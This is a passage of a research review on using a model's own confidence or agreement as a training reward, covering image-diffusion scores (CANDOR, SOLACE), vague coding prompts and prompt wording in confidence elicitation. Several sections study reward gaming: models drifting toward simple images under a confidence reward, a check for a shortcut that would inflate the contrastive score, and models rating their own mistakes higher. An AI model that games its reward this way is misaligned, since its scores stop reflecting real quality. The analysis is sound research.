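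This also counts against Kim and Cho's conclusion that confidence is most reliable when the prompt is explicit and descriptive. A detailed prompt can change which images the model makes, but it can hardly make the score more reliable if the score is nearly the same without a prompt.

The main test used a guidance strength of 7, while training uses 4.5. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test at 4.5 on training prompts, the score ranked 55.0% of GenEval pairs and 52.2% of text-rendering pairs correctly. So the score may contain a little information about correctness, perhaps because malformed objects are harder to denoise. But SOLACE trains on the text-rendering prompts, where the ranking was closer to chance and the score's correlation with file size was still −0.65.

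### Why simple images are easy to denoise

Suppose part of an image is an evenly grey wall. After the program adds noise, each point differs from grey by a random amount. The model can recover the grey by averaging over many points, and the remaining differences must be noise. In a patch of gravel, neighbouring points differ even without added noise, so the model cannot determine how much of the variation is noise.

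In *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Goodier and Campbell (2023) trained a model on small pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, which are simpler. The model denoised the unfamiliar digits better than the clothing at low noise levels, but it did better on the clothing at higher levels, where overall shape matters more than fine detail.

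Researchers had already found the same bias in likelihood, the probability density that a model assigns to an image. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles. Three kinds of model assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the training photographs.

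Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, traced this to simplicity. Models trained on the same photographs gave the highest likelihood to images of a single colour and the lowest to random noise. When the researchers made the noise simpler by averaging it over larger and larger blocks, its likelihood rose. The correlation between likelihood and compressed file size was stronger than −0.9, so file size alone would have given almost the same ranking.

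Denoising error shares likelihood's bias toward simple images because, suitably weighted, it gives a bound on the likelihood. The earlier studies compared whole collections of images, but Lee and colleagues find that simplicity also dominates the ranking of 16 images of the same thing.

### Comparing the error with and without the prompt

Serrà and colleagues corrected likelihood by comparing it with the image's compressed file size, a measure of its general complexity. CANDOR applies the same principle but uses the image model's own predictions for an empty prompt as the reference. Models that use guidance can already make these predictions, so CANDOR doesn't require a second model.

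Suppose that an image's denoising error is the product of its general difficulty h and a factor f that depends on the prompt. With c for the prompt and ∅ for an empty one,

E(c) = h × f(c) and E(∅) = h × f(∅).

Denoising confidence is then

−log E(c) = −log h − log f(c),

which is dominated by h if images differ more in difficulty than in how well they fit the prompt. The contrastive score is

D = log E(∅) − log E(c) = log f(∅) − log f(c),

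and h has dropped out.

Here is an invented example with a plain image that ignores most of the prompt and a complex one that follows it:

| Image | Error without prompt | Error with prompt | Denoising confidence | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain, unfaithful | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.05 |
| complex, faithful | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

Denoising confidence is higher for the plain image because its error is half that of the complex image. The contrastive score is higher for the complex image because the prompt reduces its error by a sixth, compared with a twentieth for the plain image. If the complex image's errors doubled to 0.96 without the prompt and 0.80 with it, its confidence would fall to 0.22 but its contrastive score would stay at 0.18.

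The score also has an interpretation in terms of probability. If log error stood in exactly for negative log-likelihood, Bayes' rule would give

D = log p(z | c) − log p(z) = log p(c | z) − log p(c),

where z is the image. The last term is the same for every image made for one prompt, so ranking by D would mean ranking by how probable the prompt is given the image. Lee and colleagues treat this only as motivation, because a difference between two bounds need not be close to the difference between the quantities they bound. Difficulty might also add to the errors instead of multiplying them, in which case it would not cancel.

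In practice, the effect of file size mostly cancels. The contrastive score's correlation with file size was only 0.12 on GenEval and 0.11 on text rendering. Its concordance was 0.60 and 0.63, meaning that it ranked about four pairs in ten in the wrong order, and statistically removing the effect of file size left both values unchanged. This is still a weak signal, similar to self-certainty among answers to the same mathematics or science question.

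Changing parts of the score shows where the information comes from:

| Version of the score | GenEval | Text rendering |
|---|---|---|
| contrastive score | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| another prompt as the reference, instead of an empty one | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| denoising confidence added back in | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| lowest noise level only | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| two lowest noise levels left out | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The lowest noise level contributes almost nothing, which fits Goodier and Campbell's finding that simplicity matters most at that level. Lee and colleagues still included it in training so that their training setup would differ from SOLACE's only in the reward.

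Ranking was not consistently more accurate for long prompts. At the guidance strength used in training, concordance was 0.615 for both the long text-rendering prompts and the short GenEval ones.

### Training on each score

Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the contrastive score for 2,000 updates, using the text-rendering prompts. They also tested the public SOLACE model and trained a second model of their own with the same setup, except that the reward was denoising confidence.

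| Model | GenEval | Text rendering |
|---|---|---|
| original | 0.687 | 0.626 |
| public SOLACE model | 0.692 | 0.626 |
| their own model trained on denoising confidence | 0.474 | 0.446 |
| CANDOR | 0.706 | 0.704 |

The model they trained on denoising confidence did worse than the original on every measure, and its images became simpler, as expected from the ranking test. Average file size fell by 36% on GenEval and 46% on text rendering. Training with CANDOR increased file size by about 11%, so the training may have rewarded some extra detail as well as fidelity to the prompt.

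CANDOR's gain in text rendering is fairly convincing. It appeared at all three checkpoints that Lee and colleagues report, and the original model scored only 0.644 at the best of five guidance strengths. CANDOR's scores from models of human preference also rose, including ImageReward, which went from 0.91 to 1.09. The GenEval gain is much less certain, because the original model reached 0.690 at its best guidance strength and CANDOR's score varied between 0.703 and 0.715 across checkpoints.

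A model could raise the contrastive score by getting worse at denoising without a prompt. To check for this, Lee and colleagues had the trained model score a fixed set of the original model's images. Its error without a prompt had fallen slightly and its error with one had barely changed, so the gap between the two had narrowed and the model had not used this shortcut. CANDOR's improvement must therefore come from the images it makes, not from greater sensitivity to the prompt when it denoises.

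CANDOR also improved models already trained on external rewards, though not on every score. For a model trained to draw requested text, it raised the GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.74 and left the text rendering score at 0.92. For a model trained on GenEval, it raised the text rendering score from 0.71 to 0.73 but lowered the GenEval score from 0.94 to 0.92.

### The conflict with SOLACE's reported gains

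Kim and Cho reported gains of 0.06 on both GenEval and text rendering, while Lee and colleagues found practically no change in either. A stricter or more lenient test cannot fully explain the difference, because on GenEval the original model scored about 0.04 higher in Lee and colleagues' evaluation than in Kim and Cho's, while the SOLACE model scored about 0.02 lower.

The test descriptions differ. Kim and Cho describe a rule that gives partial credit for counting, so an image with five surfboards instead of four would earn 0.75. The official GenEval checker would give that image zero. But partial credit can only raise a score, so it cannot explain why their original model scored lower.

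Guidance is a more plausible source of error. Kim and Cho report a guidance strength of 7 for testing in their text, but 4.5 for both training and testing in their table of settings. Lee and colleagues found that raising the strength from 4.5 to 7 increased the original model's text-rendering score by 0.05, almost as much as SOLACE's reported gain. There is no evidence that Kim and Cho tested the two models at different strengths, but even a small mismatch in settings could produce a gain of this size. Baselines also vary between laboratories, and Liu and colleagues measured a text-rendering score of 0.59 for the same original model.

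In the new evaluation, SOLACE also no longer appeared to repair the model trained on PickScore. Lee and colleagues found that SOLACE lowered that model's GenEval score from 0.75 to 0.72 and its text-rendering score from 0.73 to 0.68.

The new evaluation deserves more weight on these tasks because all the models ran under one protocol and started from the same random noise. But Lee and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and the public SOLACE model may differ from the one that produced the published numbers. They also did not repeat the user study, in which people clearly preferred SOLACE's images. That study remains the best evidence in SOLACE's favour. The ranking test does not contradict it, because the test covered correctness and not visual appeal.

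The drop to 0.474 is harder to interpret because the public SOLACE model, trained on the same kind of reward with nearly the same reported settings, was not damaged in this way. One difference is that Kim and Cho describe adding the same noise samples to every image in a group, while Lee and colleagues drew new ones for each image. New samples make comparisons less precise, but they should not create a preference for simple images. Other details of the code could also be responsible, as could chance, since Lee and colleagues used a single random seed. Their run shows that training on denoising confidence can badly damage a model, but not how often this happens.

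CANDOR's own gains also come from one seed and one base model. The ranking test is stronger evidence than any of the training runs because it compares many thousands of images and involves no training that could go wrong.

### Rewarding an image model for being less certain

If confidence favours plain images, the obvious remedy is to reward low confidence instead, as Chen and colleagues did for Janus-Pro in *IRIS*. A patch of clear sky is presumably easy to predict from the patches around it, so certainty about image tokens may also measure how simple an image is.

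They tested whether to reward higher or lower certainty, separately for the words of the model's own description and for the image. Lowering certainty about the words alone had little effect. Lowering it for the words while raising it for the image made quality drop quickly. Lowering certainty about the image alone worked at first, but quality deteriorated after about 200 updates. Only lowering both gave gains that lasted through all 800 updates.

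In a comparison on 100 prompts, 15 people picked the best of three images. They chose the IRIS image 45% of the time, the image from a model trained on four external rewards 42% of the time, and the original model's image 13% of the time. IRIS also raised the smaller Janus-Pro model's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.72, with large gains in placing objects and none in counting them. The larger version barely improved, from 0.76 to 0.77.

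Uncertainty does not measure quality either, since completely random tokens would maximise it. When Chen and colleagues increased uncertainty directly instead of using GRPO, the model produced meaningless images within hundreds of updates. They argue that GRPO is safer because it only chooses among images the model already makes. Even so, more detail did not always mean more accuracy. When asked for a couch below a potted plant, the trained model wrote a long description that put the plant in front of the couch.

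Whether to reward higher or lower certainty therefore depends on the kind of model and output. Rewarding higher certainty helped some language models with mathematics, where correct solutions are often the more predictable ones. Rewarding lower certainty helped Janus-Pro, whose predictable images were dull. Neither would work for Stable Diffusion 3.5, because its concordances of 0.48 and 0.51 would only become 0.52 and 0.49 if reversed, and all four values are close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

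## What vague task prompts do to a model's agreement with itself

A language model can be uncertain about the answer, the request or the output format. If a user asks for the year of an obscure battle, the model may not know it. If the user asks for a sorted list of names, the model may know how to sort but not whether to go by first name or surname. If the user asks what a reviewer thought of a film, the model may know but be unsure whether to write "positive" or a full sentence. Each kind of uncertainty can lower token confidence or make samples disagree, so a low score alone isn't enough to tell which kind caused it.

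*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) found that vague task prompts made a model's programs disagree more on average, but on most tasks in its main collection, ten programs in a row still behaved identically. A vague prompt mainly adds uncertainty about the request, and several programming tools rely on this causing disagreement. They ask the user a question only when the model's programs behave differently.

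### How the tasks became vague

Richter and Papadakis used 378 beginners' tasks from MBPP, 164 short functions from HumanEval and 182 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, all in Python. The vague versions came from two earlier studies. For MBPP, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, had GPT-4 rewrite every task in three ways:

| Version | "Write a function to ..." |
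|---|---|
| original | get the n smallest items from a dataset |
| incomplete | get items from a dataset |
| ambiguous | select the smallest of a data group |
| contradictory | get the n smallest items from a dataset, but return one item only |

Five researchers checked the results. They found the intended flaw in 93% of the rewritten tasks and corrected the rest by hand.

These changes are severe. Nobody could guess from the incomplete version that the user wants the smallest items, and no program can satisfy the contradictory version. Richter and Papadakis count a program as correct if it passes the original tests, so low accuracy here is not evidence that a model interprets prompts poorly.

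In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini delete one requirement from each task in the other two collections, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, but keep the examples. In one HumanEval task, the model must insert a number between every two neighbouring elements of a list. The vague version omits where to insert it, but still includes an example in which inserting 4 into [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 4, 2, 4, 3]. Such examples probably explain why vagueness reduced accuracy much less on these collections than on MBPP. With one attempt per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 5.0 points on HumanEval and 2.3 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 35.7 to 66.8 on the three versions of MBPP.

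### More disagreement on average, none on most tasks

Programs are hard to compare as text because a small edit can change the result. *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (Zhang, Cheng and Hu, 2026) gives the example of replacing range(n) with range(n+1). Richter and Papadakis therefore ran every program on the inputs from the original tests and grouped programs that gave the same output on all of them. They measured disagreement as the chance that two random programs for a task give different outputs on a random input.

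The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. Vague wording raised average disagreement by a factor of 2.79. The study illustrates this increase with Claude's results. The table shows the percentage of vague MBPP tasks on which all programs behaved identically, first with ten samples and then with 25.

| MBPP version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
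| ambiguous | 59.8 → 52.6 | 50.3 → 43.9 | 73.0 → 23.8 |
| incomplete | 66.1 → 59.5 | 56.1 → 48.4 | 50.3 → 43.4 |
| contradictory | 64.6 → 61.6 | 57.1 → 50.3 | 57.4 → 50.0 |

Average disagreement rose because some tasks produced a lot of it. With ten samples, two of Claude's programs for an ambiguous task differed on a random input 15.8% of the time on average. Since 59.8% of these tasks showed no disagreement, the rate on the others must have averaged about 39%.

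One pair of numbers in the table looks wrong: Qwen3's agreement falls from 73.0% at ten samples to 23.8% at 25, which is too steep a drop for independent samples. If every task had the same chance of producing a deviating program, 73.0% at ten samples would imply about 46% at 25, and differences between tasks would only raise that figure. Richter and Papadakis mention that model providers may reuse stored responses, though they varied sessions and access keys to avoid this. Without that pair, agreement ranges from 50.3% to 66.1% at ten samples and from 43.4% to 61.6% at 25.

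Ten identical programs are also weak evidence that the model interprets the task in only one way. If 26% of its programs behaved differently, all ten sampled programs would still agree about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% differ takes about 300 samples per task, which would cost over $391 for the MBPP tasks with Claude.

### Agreement on a reading the user did not intend

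The invented task "Write a function that adds up the even numbers from a to b" does not specify whether the range includes b.

| a, b | Result if b counts | Result if b does not count |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 2, 8 | 20 | 12 |

Suppose the user wants b left out, and the model writes ten programs that all include it. The programs agree perfectly, but their accuracy is zero. If the user had wanted b included, the same programs would have been 100% accurate with the same agreement score. The score depends only on the programs, so it cannot measure whether they do what the user wanted.

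The same thing happens with unmodified tasks. One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests expected the largest whole number.

For GPT-4.1-mini, Richter and Papadakis report how often ten identical programs were wrong. The figures are percentages of all tasks:

| Tasks | All ten identical | Identical and wrong | Identical and wrong, original wording |
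|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3 | 23.0 | 11.1 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1 | 32.3 | 11.1 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1 | 49.7 | 11.1 |
| HumanEval, vague | 76.2 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, vague | 53.3 | 31.9 | 32.4 |

When all ten programs agreed on an incomplete MBPP task, they were wrong 58% of the time, compared with 14% on HumanEval, where examples remained in the prompt. Vagueness made no difference on LiveCodeBench, where the programs often agreed but were wrong even with the full description, presumably because the problems are hard.

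Agreement also depends on the test inputs. In the invented task, both readings give the same output for the input 1, 5. Without access to the original tests, a training program would have to generate its own inputs. When Richter and Papadakis did this for Claude, wrong agreement rose by 3% to 14% on most of the vague collections, although it nearly halved on LiveCodeBench. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) uses this kind of agreement for training and warns that a wrong program can score well if many samples share a bug or the inputs miss the relevant case.

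Richter and Papadakis also simulated a system that asks a question whenever its programs disagree, with another language model playing the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, but the share of tasks where its programs agreed on a wrong answer rose from 23.0% to 48.7%. Each conversation ended only when all the programs agreed, so the final figures add up to 100% and agreement no longer indicated whether the programs were correct.

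### Disagreement when nothing is wrong

Vagueness can also make good answers look unreliable. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" The answer could be 256 (the total) or 21 (the number before the difficulty stops increasing). A predictor based on disagreement among sampled answers estimated a 73.8% chance of error, though either answer is acceptable.

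Confidence scores identify ambiguous questions poorly. On a set of questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or not, six scores from Llama-3.1-8B each had an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.55. Classifiers that used the model's internal state reached 0.71 to 0.73, so the model holds some information about ambiguity that the scores don't capture. Uncertainty about the request also seems to differ internally from uncertainty about the answer. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), training a detector to recognise ambiguous questions did not reliably make it better at recognising unsure answers, and sometimes made it much worse.

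### When only the output format is unclear

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compares ten minimal prompts with ten full instructions on each of several datasets. For film reviews, one minimal prompt adds "All in all, the film was" after the review. A full instruction asks for the sentiment and lists the permitted answers, "negative" and "positive". In the main test, a program reads the model's probability for each label as the next token and picks the more probable one.

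After minimal prompts, Llama-3.1-8B assigned the label words probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹. This is unsurprising, since "great" or "dull" would finish the sentence more naturally than "positive". Full instructions usually made the labels far more probable. They also made results more stable on multiple-choice questions, where accuracy typically varied by 2 to 3 points from one full instruction to another, compared with 20 to 30 points from one minimal prompt to another. Average accuracy was only about 3 points higher with full instructions. There were exceptions, including a news dataset on which minimal prompts did better.

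A model can have the answer even when it gives the labels low probabilities. Suppose "positive" has a probability of 0.00001 and "negative" 0.000001. "Positive" is ten times as likely as "negative", but together they have a probability of only 0.0011%, so most of the uncertainty is about what kind of word comes next.

Pecher and colleagues trained classifiers on the model's internal activations to look for answers that the output did not show. On film reviews and news, the classifiers recovered the right label almost as well after minimal prompts as after full instructions. On multiple-choice questions, they did about 10 points worse after minimal prompts, so the wording there affected more than the format of the output. However, the classifiers learned from labelled examples, so part of the skill may have come from that training rather than from the model.

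Prompts that gave the labels higher probabilities also tended to give higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.757 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.532 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.337 for Llama-2-13B. This correlation could help someone choose a prompt, but it doesn't show that, among outputs to the same prompt, the more confident ones are better.

### What an agreement or certainty reward would probably do

Neither Richter and Papadakis nor Pecher and colleagues trained a model on these scores, so the consequences for training are an inference. With a majority-vote reward, if all ten programs share a wrong reading, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If nine share it and one follows the user's intention, the nine get an advantage of +0.33 and the correct one gets −3. Larger groups would more often include a rare correct program, so they could do more harm on vague tasks.

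Over many updates, the model would probably settle on the reading it already produced most often. That is useful if most users want that reading, but it would remove the disagreement among the model's answers that could have prompted a clarifying question to the user.

No score computed from the model alone can fully solve this. Suppose 70% of the people who write the even-numbers prompt want b included. If two programs differ only on this point, the score ranks them the same way for every user, so its ranking matches what the user wants at most 70% of the time. If users are evenly divided, its concordance on such pairs is exactly 0.5. Kim and Cho's preference for explicit prompts in image training therefore makes sense, even if the prompt hardly affects their score.

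A reward for token certainty would probably correct the format of the model's output first, as it did in mathematics. Unlike a vote, it would also keep training the model on tasks where all the programs behave alike, because the model is still more confident in the text of some programs than others. If all the programs are based on the same misreading of the prompt, the reward would just favour the most predictable way of writing the wrong program.

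The nearest training evidence comes from ordinary programming tasks. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on LiveCodeBench to write programs that behave like the majority of its own sampled programs. In one run, average accuracy rose from 30.8% to 36.9%, but the share of tasks with at least one correct program in 64 attempts fell from 48.9% to 45.0%, which is within the margin of error. They attribute the lack of further progress to the model's tendency to agree on wrong programs.

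Zhang and colleagues leave out the tasks with the most disagreement among programs, as well as those on which all programs agree, since the model has either mastered these or fails them consistently. Training on the remaining tasks improved three models by 2.7% to 4.0% in relative terms, whereas training on all tasks made two of them worse. This filter would not reliably catch vague tasks. If most programs reflect the same misreading and a few do not, the task shows moderate disagreement and stays in the training set. Asking a model to spot vague tasks may not work well either. In Larbi and colleagues' tests, the correlation between models' verdicts and the truth ranged from −0.10 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect.

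A direct experiment would use tasks with two plausible readings, each with its own set of tests. Every task would have a vague prompt and a clear prompt for each reading, plus a version of each clear prompt without instructions on the output format. Before training, researchers could measure within-prompt concordance for agreement and token certainty, treating each reading in turn as correct. They could then train separate copies of a model on the clear prompts and the vague ones, using agreement, token certainty, or, for comparison, a random reward. If vagueness makes training entrench a default reading, the copies trained on vague prompts should produce fewer programs that follow the other reading, even when given a clear prompt for it. If the problem is only the format, adding one line about the expected output should remove most of the difference.

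## How the wording of the question changes the confidence a model reports

The text around an answer can change its confidence score even when the answer stays the same. In Kim and Kang's experiment, token confidence was usually worse than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones when the answers followed the bare question, but usually better when they followed the prompt that had produced them. A researcher who tested only one of these texts could have wrongly concluded that one measure was generally better.

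### The same answers after different text

The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the questions came from four collections covering trivia, science, common misconceptions and exam subjects. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had 734 to 1,155 answers. The prompt asked for a best guess, as short as possible, and the probability that it was right, and the model gave both in a single reply.

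Kim and Kang measured token confidence by giving the model a chosen text followed by the same answer and reading off the probability of each token in the answer. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. They also built up the prompt piece by piece to see which part mattered. AUROC is again the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one.

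| User's message | Start of the reply | AUROC | Average token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| bare question, then "Answer:" | the answer itself | 0.568 | 0.149 |
| question | "Answer:" | 0.549 | 0.185 |
| question | "Guess:" | 0.611 | 0.229 |
| question, with a request for a short guess only | "Guess:" | 0.719 | 0.582 |
| full prompt without the request for a probability | "Guess:" | 0.759 | 0.663 |
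| full prompt | "Guess:" | 0.757 | 0.732 |

Token confidence ranked answers better after the full prompt than after the bare question in all 20 combinations. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both cases, because it was always taken from the original reply. In 13 combinations, the choice of prompt changed which measure ranked answers better, and in 8 of those the better measure's lead was statistically clear with both prompts.

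The instruction mattered much more than the position of the answer. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the reply made little difference. Asking for a short guess and nothing else raised AUROC by about 0.11 and more than doubled the average confidence. Asking for a probability raised the average further but did not change the ranking.

Output format is a likely cause of the effect, though Kim and Kang do not attribute it to any single element of the prompt. After a bare question, a chat model may well start with "The capital of", so a one-word answer gets a low probability even if the model almost always gives that answer in longer replies. The size of this reduction varies by question, which can change how answers rank. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of replying to one question with a single word, and an 80% chance of picking the right word if it does, so the right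 answer scores 0.08. On another question, it has a 30% chance of replying with a single word and a 50% chance of picking a certain wrong one, which scores 0.15. An instruction that makes one-word replies nearly certain changes the scores to about 0.8 and 0.5, so the right answer now ranks higher.

Two other results fit this explanation. On multiple-choice questions, where even the simplest prompt asked for only a letter, changing the wording shifted AUROC by just 0.043 on average and never changed which measure did better. In base models, which have not learned to reply in a chat style, token confidence improved in only 9 of 20 combinations, although many of their replies were unusable.

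The average confidence is high after the full prompt partly because the model had picked the most probable tokens after that same prompt. But this selection cannot explain most of the improvement in ranking. Kim and Kang repeated the test with answers produced by the short-guess prompt, so the full prompt had no part in selecting them. For these answers, the AUROC was 0.573 after the bare question and 0.730 after the full prompt.

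Training methods such as Intuitor measure token confidence with the prompt that produced the output still in context, which is the favourable case. A program that scored finished outputs with other text in place of that prompt could lose much of the signal.

### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Each model gave one answer per question, so all of these AUROC values compare answers to different questions. A reward has to distinguish between answers to the same question. Kim and Kang came closer to testing this when they replaced the model's guess with either the reference answer or another model's wrong answer to the same question. The model then wrote only the probability.

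The reference answer was rated only 5.6 points higher on average than the other answer in the pair. It got the higher rating in 32% of pairs, the same rating in 46% and the lower one in 22%, for a within-prompt concordance of 0.55, far below the 0.702 for answers to different questions. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the pairs come from questions that at least one other model got wrong. Still, we would expect a drop if stated confidence mostly reflects how hard the question looks. The models did recognise absurd answers, giving the answer to an unrelated question an average rating of 18%.

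The form of a correct answer affected the rating more than correctness did. The trivia collection lists several accepted forms of each answer. When the standard form differed from the first listed alternative, the models rated the standard form 15 points higher, though both were correct. When Kim and Kang supplied the first alternative as the correct answer, the models rated it slightly lower on average than the plausible wrong answer. The standard form matched the models' own correct answers in 77% of cases and the alternative did in 18%, so the rating may partly measure how closely an answer resembles what the model would have written.

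This would be a problem in training, because a model's usual mistakes also resemble what it would have written. On questions it had got wrong, a model rated its own wrong answer 4.4 points above another model's wrong answer and about as high as the right answer.

### Scales, words and ratings stuck at the top

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of the assessment prompt. Three asked for a probability on different scales (0 to 1, 0% to 100%, and 0 to 10). Two replaced the word "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". The last two offered 13 phrases, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", either as plain text or as lettered options. The researchers converted every reply to a number between 0 and 1.

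Across the seven versions of the confidence question, ratings had an average standard deviation of about 0.087. When Xia and colleagues instead worded the task prompt in ten ways and kept only answers with the same meaning, the average was 0.014. Changing the number range or the key word made less difference than switching to phrases, and models of up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble with the lettered options. The "certainty" version, as printed, also asks for a number from 0 to 10, so the comparison of key words does not isolate the effect of the word. Xia and colleagues measured how closely the ratings agreed but not which ones tracked correctness, so the results do not identify the best version.

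Many small models use little of the confidence scale when the prompt is minimal. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions and told them to state their confidence as a percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95% or higher, and two models never went below 50%. The few lower ratings carried some information, since AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683.

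Such ratings would make a poor reward for GRPO, because it gets no training signal from a group of identical scores and magnifies small differences within other groups.

Cacioli also tried ten verbal classes instead of a percentage, and accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. I don't think this is evidence against verbal scales. The instruction, as printed, asked how likely "the answer above" was to be correct, but there was no answer above it, and the instruction didn't include a request to answer the question. Most of the models probably named a class without answering the question.

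Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one does spread the ratings out. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked 15 model configurations, including recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, how probable a statement was before and after a new piece of information. The five-estimate format made extreme values less common in every configuration, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points, but in some it also made the estimates respond less to the new information. In 13 of the 15 configurations, estimates moved less when the information began with "Someone said that" than when the prompt presented it as something the model had learned. The models were judging everyday statements and not their own answers, so these results don't show whether the five-estimate format would help with self-assessment.

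### Answers presented as the model's own

Apparent authorship also affects the rating. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, took multiple-choice questions and showed models each of the four options in turn, either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The model had not chosen the option in either case. Average confidence was higher when the option appeared as the model's own reply, by the following number of percentage points:

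| Way of asking | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| written percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| seven verbal levels | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The effect varied widely between models. When the models wrote their confidence as a percentage, the effect was 1.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 35.4 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. One prompt also used "your answer" where the other used "the answer", so the option's place in the conversation may not be the only cause.

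Since only one of the four options can be right, their confidence ratings should add up to 100%. Depending on how the question was worded, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own replies, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a rating, which reduced the expected calibration error by 10 to 26 points in their tests.

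The benefit for training could be much smaller, because GRPO cancels any rise in confidence that all the answers in a group share. But the rise was uneven, and some wrong options were rated near zero when presented as the user's answer and up to 60% when presented as the model's own. Presenting answers as the user's might therefore also improve the ranking, though Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not measure ranking separately. It would not remove every bias towards the model's own answers, because in Kim and Kang's test all the answers appeared in the model's own reply and the models still preferred their own mistakes to those of others.

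### Asking a model to check its answer

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested self-verification, in which a model picks an answer and then judges whether that answer is correct. The score is the probability of "True", as in Kadavath and colleagues' experiments. Phalod worded the assessment prompt in two ways, as a question about whether the answer was correct and as an instruction to audit it. Phalod compared both versions with a token confidence measure based on the answer's average log-probability per token. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

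The table gives AUROC, with the plain wording before the slash and the audit wording after it.

| Model | ARC, token confidence | ARC, self-verification | TruthfulQA, token confidence | TruthfulQA, self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 / 0.879 | 0.593 | 0.667 / 0.665 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 / 0.770 | 0.611 | 0.548 / 0.620 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 / 0.755 | 0.590 | 0.608 / 0.624 |
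| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 / 0.489 | 0.614 | 0.494 / 0.524 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 / 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.363 / 0.372 |

On the science questions, self-verification helped three models a great deal, and the wording made almost no difference. On TruthfulQA, the gains were small or negative. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, self-verification did better or worse than token confidence depending on the wording. TinyLlama scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rate its wrong answers above its right ones. A plausible reason for the difference between the two sets of questions is that a model can catch a slip in its reasoning on a second look but will confirm a misconception it has absorbed. Phalod offers a similar interpretation but notes that the two sets differ in other ways too.

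DeepSeek's poor results may be due more to the test than to the model. It chose the right answer to only 27.8% of the science questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model had been trained to reason at length before answering, and the test did not let it do so.

The large gains on ARC also depend on a weak baseline. When Phalod used the answer's total log-probability, without adjusting for length, Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.753 on ARC and 0.742 on TruthfulQA. Self-verification still did better on ARC but clearly worse on TruthfulQA, and it requires a second run of the model. The comparison is approximate because using the total also changes which answers the model picks.

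### Why stable ratings can still be wrong

Larger models' ratings depend less on how the request is worded. Xia and colleagues compared the ratings each model gave under the seven versions of the assessment prompt and found stronger correlations for larger models. This is some evidence that stated confidence reflects more than the wording of the prompt.

But consistent ratings can still be inaccurate. Adding 20 points to every rating leaves a correlation unchanged, as long as the scale has room. Kale (2025) found in *Look It Up* that large commercial models can be miscalibrated too. Web search raised GPT-5's accuracy on questions about past facts from 75.5% to 90.7%, but it worsened calibration across the study's four models by inflating their confidence.

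A high correlation can also come entirely from differences between questions. Suppose 85% of the variation in ratings reflects how hard each question looks, and the other 15% is noise that changes with the wording. Ratings from two wordings would then correlate at 0.85 but be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

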